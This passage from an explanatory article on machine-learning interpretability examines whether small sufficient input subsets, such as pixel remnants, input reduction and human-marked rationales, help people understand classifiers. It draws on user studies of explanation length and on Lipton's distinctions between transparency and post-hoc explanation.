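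On these figures, ResNet18 has an F of 0.996 and an I of 0.95. Its index F·I is 0.95, higher than Hide-and-Seek's 0.92 on the same collection, even though people could hardly interpret the visible pixels.

### Real patterns or overconfidence

Carter and colleagues argue that these remnants contain real statistical patterns. A network trained only to reduce its errors has no reason to prefer a boat's hull to a few pixels that go with boats just as reliably. To test this, they trained new networks on the remnants alone and measured their accuracy on the remnants of new pictures. If the patterns were quirks of one trained network, they should be of little use to another. Here are the results, with the network that chose the pixels at the top:

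| Network trained | Full pictures | 5% chosen by ResNet20 | 5% chosen by ResNet18 | 5% chosen by VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 92.6% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.6% |

The new networks did learn from the remnants, but the results also suggest label leakage. Accuracy depends almost entirely on which network chose the pixels, rather than which network learned from them. ResNet20 and VGG16 even did better with the 5% of pixels that ResNet18 chose than with full pictures. We would expect this if the choice of pixels revealed ResNet18's answer, because the search kept whatever supported that answer. The experiment therefore cannot separate the evidence in the pixels from the information in their selection.

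Networks trained on a random 5% of pixels avoid this problem because the choice of pixels doesn't depend on the class. They were right 50% to 54% of the time, so scattered pixels do hold information about the class, though much less than the table suggests.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, found the same mismatch between people and models in text but explained it differently. Their method, input reduction, repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's confidence, as long as the prediction stays the same. They use beam search to look for the shortest result. In one example, a model had to find the answer to "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" in a paragraph. Input reduction cut the question to "did" and left the paragraph intact. The model gave the same correct answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78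 to 0.91.

The reduced texts averaged 1.5 words for pairs of sentences and 2.3 for questions. Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers examples that the models had answered correctly, in full or reduced form:

| Task | People's score, full text | People's score, reduced text |
|---|---|---|
| Question about a paragraph | 80.6 | 31.7 |
| Question about a picture | 76.1 | 40.6 |
| Sentence pair, the second follows from the first | 76.4 | 27.7 |
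| Sentence pair, the two contradict each other | 76.2 | 60.6 |
| Sentence pair, neither | 55.4 | 52.7 |

The score is the percentage of correct answers, except for questions about a paragraph, where it measures overlap with the correct answer. The last row hardly changes, probably because "neither" is the natural answer when there is too little information. Workers split almost evenly when asked to choose between the reduced text and random words of the same length.

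Feng and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, arguing that the models never learned to give fragments low confidence and so stay confident after the evidence is removed. If that is right, a small sufficient set may show more about how a model reacts to unusual inputs than about how it classifies ordinary ones. If Carter and colleagues are right, the set shows something the model learned. Each explanation could be right in some cases, but under either one, a tiny set can mean nothing to a reader.

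### Passages that people choose

The reverse test checks whether the evidence that people find convincing is enough for a model. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, used six collections of texts in which people had marked the evidence for each label. On average, the marked passages covered between 11% and 35% of the text, far more than the one or two words that input reduction often leaves. The comparison is rough because some annotators were told to mark all the evidence.

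They scored these passages on four types of model, using a version of sufficiency in which higher scores are better. On five of the six collections, the passages had lower sufficiency for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for logistic regression or a random forest, which are much simpler. Their comprehensiveness for RoBERTa was only 0.3 to 0.5.

Some low scores came from mistakes in what people marked. For a claim about an album's release date, the marked passage left out the album's title, and its sufficiency was 0.005. In a comment with two personal attacks, someone marked only one. That passage had a sufficiency of 1.0 but a comprehensiveness of 0.001, because the other attack was enough by itself. Other low scores came from flaws in the model. One pair of sentences described a man as sitting and as lying down, and people marked the words for those two positions. Those words are enough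 to show a contradiction, but the model had not learned that rule, and their sufficiency was 0.002.

A harmless comment in which people had marked nothing scored 0.97 on sufficiency because the model classifies an empty text as harmless. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each passage with a blank input. Their corrected sufficiency has the same formula as the simple confidence gain of Selvaraj and colleagues, apart from limits that keep the result between 0 and 1.

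Passages with low scores also did not always make the label harder to predict. On a collection of reading questions, sufficiency was 0.85, so RoBERTa lost some confidence, but it was more accurate with the passages alone than with the full text. Choosing masks by how well they preserve the model's confidence could therefore reject passages that would help both the reader and the model.

### The case for short explanations

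Short explanations have advantages. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Narayanan and colleagues in which 100 participants responded more slowly and were less satisfied when explanations were larger. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study of house-price models in which people found it harder to predict a model's output from longer explanations. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports a finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that people were most accurate when explanations made of named concepts contained at most eight concepts.

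In *Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), participants compared explanations of a meeting schedule and strongly preferred the shorter ones, which they judged easier to understand. But people can feel they understand something without being able to use it.

A small visible part can also show that a classifier gave a correct answer for a bad reason. Carter and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on rulers, which doctors had placed in the picture when they already suspected cancer. They also cite earlier work on networks that relied on source tags, which mark where a picture came from. In their own tests on ImageNet, a network needed on average only 9% of the picture to stay at least 90% confident. For a pizza, those pixels were mostly on the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light they were in the sky. A mask that showed half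 of the picture might have included the pizza too, making the problem easy to miss.

A small visible part of an image is easier to understand when a person can name what it shows, such as a ruler or a patch of sky. A developer could not tell what to fix from fifty scattered pixels, even though they make up just as small a part of the image.

A short explanation can also leave out things that the reader needs. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) gives the example of Bob, who comes home to find some of his milk gone because two roommates each took some. It argues that the better explanation names both roommates, and cites psychological studies in which people often preferred explanations with more causes. A mask that shows only one of several bleeds in a brain scan has the same fault as an explanation that names only one roommate.

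### User studies of explanation size

The most direct test of the visible part's size is by Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* They trained networks to classify film reviews from 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the words. Crowd workers saw only those words, or the same number of random words, and guessed whether the full review was positive or negative. The model had classified all 100 reviews correctly, so the right guess was also the model's answer. The table gives the workers' F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for perfect answers, on negative reviews:

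| Share visible | Fraction hidden | Words chosen by the model | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| 20% | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.70 |

People do better when they see more words, so the comparison with random words matters most. With 10% of the words visible, people did no better with the model's choice of words than with random ones. The advantage of the model's choice grew to 0.10 at 40% and then stopped growing. The masks that hid the largest fraction of the words were therefore the least useful to people.

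The study is limited to one collection and one method, and the passages of each length came from a separately trained network. Workers could guess a review's sentiment from its words without knowing anything about the model. Shen and colleagues conclude only that the shortest passages are largely not the best, and that designers need to balance brevity against giving people enough to read.

A task that people cannot solve from general knowledge gives a better test of whether they understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. Each graph had either a peak or a valley across 15% of its length, and the AI classified the graph by which one it had. Random bumps elsewhere made the peak or valley hard to spot, so a coloured band marked it. Participants practised on 20 graphs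 with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

When the band was in the correct place, people were right 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Baer and colleagues moved the band so that it covered only 70% of the correct region, accuracy fell to 54%. The band stayed the same size, so both explanations would get the same score on a measure based on size. Even when the band marked the correct 15% of the graph, only 14 of 51 people could say that the AI was using peaks and valleys.

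Two related studies tested explanations that are not masks. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) compared written explanations of restaurant recommendations with more complex ones that combined text with another format, and did not find that the added complexity harmed understanding. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge a language model's answers to reasoning questions, which came with explanations of different lengths. They estimated that people recognised a wrong answer 25% of the time when the explanation was short, 54% when it was medium and 31% when it was long. Only seven of the answers were wrong, so the estimate for each length rests on a few questions, and the differences may come from those questions rather than the length of the explanations.

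Other things besides size also make an explanation hard. In a study by Lage and colleagues, people used sets of rules to recommend food and medicine to imaginary aliens. Introducing newly defined concepts affected their performance more than repeating terms did. The fraction hidden gives every visible feature the same weight, whether it is a familiar word or a column the reader has never heard of.

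### How the features were combined

Even if a smaller visible part were always easier to read, the model might not be easier to understand. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, separates several meanings of the word. Three of them concern transparency, or how the model works:

- A model is simulatable if a person can go through its whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation.
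- It is algorithmically transparent if we understand how its training behaves, for example whether it always reaches the same solution.

Post-hoc explanations are a separate category. People produce them after the model has made its decision, and they can be useful without revealing how the model works. A mask is a post-hoc explanation because it shows which features were enough for the decision but not how the model combined them.

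A mask shows which words a model needs, but not how the model uses them. In Tagaris and Stafylopatis's example, "Although the food wasn't bad, we didn't have a good time", the two most important words are "didn't" and "good". Suppose one model classifies a review as negative if "didn't" comes before "good" in the same clause, and another does so if both words appear anywhere. Both models need exactly these two words, so the mask is the same and I is 0.82. A reader would probably assume that the model had interpreted the negation correctly. But the second model would also classify "The food was good and we didn't wait long" as negative.

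The score can also fall when researchers improve a model. Feng and colleagues trained their models further to be unsure about reduced texts. Accuracy on normal texts hardly changed, but the average reduced question about a paragraph grew from 2.3 words to 5.0. The researchers describe the new models as more interpretable, but the models would rank lower by the fraction hidden. Carter and colleagues found that averaging the outputs of several networks raised accuracy and enlarged the sufficient sets, which they regard as progress.

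They also found that sufficient sets were smaller for pictures that a network had misclassified, even though it was less confident about them. Kelly and colleagues, however, estimated that wrong answers from fifteen ImageNet networks needed slightly more of the picture than right ones. The two groups tested sufficiency differently, so a small set does not reliably indicate whether a decision is good or bad.

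Lipton asks researchers who call a model interpretable to say what they mean by the word, and to show that a post-hoc explanation achieves its stated purpose. If the purpose of a mask is to help people predict the model, researchers have to test how well people predict its output on new inputs. The sentence about the food and the wait would be a good test item, because the two invented models classify it differently.
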